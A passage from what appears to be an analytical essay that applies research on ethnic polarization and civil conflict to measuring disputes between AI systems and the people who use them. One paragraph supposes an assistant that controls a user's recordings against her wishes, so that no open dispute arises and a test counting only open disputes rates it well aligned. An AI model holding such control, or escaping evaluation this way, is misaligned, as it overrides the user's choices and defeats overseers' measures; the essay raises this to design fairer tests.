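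Among individual countries, the relationship between polarization and conflict is loose. Esteban and colleagues rank 15 countries with about average fractionalization by polarization. Six of the seven least polarized had some conflict between 1960 and 2008, compared with only four of the seven most polarized. But the conflicts in the most polarized group were much longer, totaling 187 years compared with 25 in the least polarized group, counting simultaneous conflicts separately. Myanmar alone accounts for 117 of the 187 years. In this small sample, polarization is associated more with long conflicts than with whether a country had any conflict.

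Past conflict was a much stronger predictor than ethnic divisions. A measure of the statistical model's fit was 0.13 with the three indices and population, and rose to 0.37 when the researchers added whether there had been conflict in the previous period. The death thresholds are not adjusted for population, so large countries reach them more easily, and the data exclude violence between groups that does not involve the government.

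The evidence about prizes is weaker than the evidence about polarization. Repression can result from conflict as well as raise its stakes. Esteban and colleagues used long-term averages of the governance measures to reduce this problem, but those averages include years of conflict. When their review also controlled for region and period, and included group cohesion, the combined effect of fractionalization and private prizes was no longer significant for battle deaths, though it was for a broader index of unrest that includes riots and assassinations.

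Mayoral and Ray (2021) later looked at the size of the groups involved rather than at whole countries. They argue that conflict is associated with larger groups when the prize is public and with smaller groups when it is private, and they built this contrast into their empirical analysis. This usefully extends the same idea, but it is not an independent check, because both authors also worked on the 2012 study.

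Gubler and Selway found that civil war is strongly related to whether the divisions in a society cut across one another. An index based on a single division cannot measure this.

### What carries over to AI systems

The arithmetic applies to any population, so replacing fractionalization with polarization won't solve the problem of headcounts. With people on one side and copies of an AI system on the other, polarization is half the area score, so headcounts distort it in the same way.

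The distinction between public and private prizes probably does carry over, because it concerns what is at stake rather than who the parties are. When many people share an assistant, its rules about what to refuse are a public prize, since one policy applies to everyone, including those who opposed it. Limited computing time is a private prize, because one user's share leaves less for the others. The civil-conflict results give some reason to report polarization alongside the area score for disputes over shared rules. Two large camps of users might then be a more serious warning than ten small ones, even though their area score would be lower. This extrapolates from armed conflict between ethnic groups to disputes over software, and it may not hold.

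Identification is much harder to transfer to AI systems. The squared term in the polarization index is based on the assumption that people in a large group feel stronger because they belong to it and do more for one another. Esteban and colleagues estimated cohesion from survey questions about topics such as helping others and belonging to a local community. Copies of an AI system might cooperate perfectly because they have the same goal, or might have no concern for one another, and we can't tell which from the number of copies.

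The theory also treats conflict as a contest in which each side spends resources to improve its chances. The assistant in the flat already controls Mira's recordings, so it doesn't have to spend anything to keep them. If she cannot change the setting, there may be no visible struggle. Open conflict could therefore be rarest where an AI system has the most control, and a test that counted only open disputes would rate that system well aligned.

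A fair test would calculate scores for many deployed systems, then compare them with later outcomes such as complaints, attempts to override the system, and users leaving. Researchers would also have to interview people who could do none of these things, such as patients whose hospital uses a system they never see.
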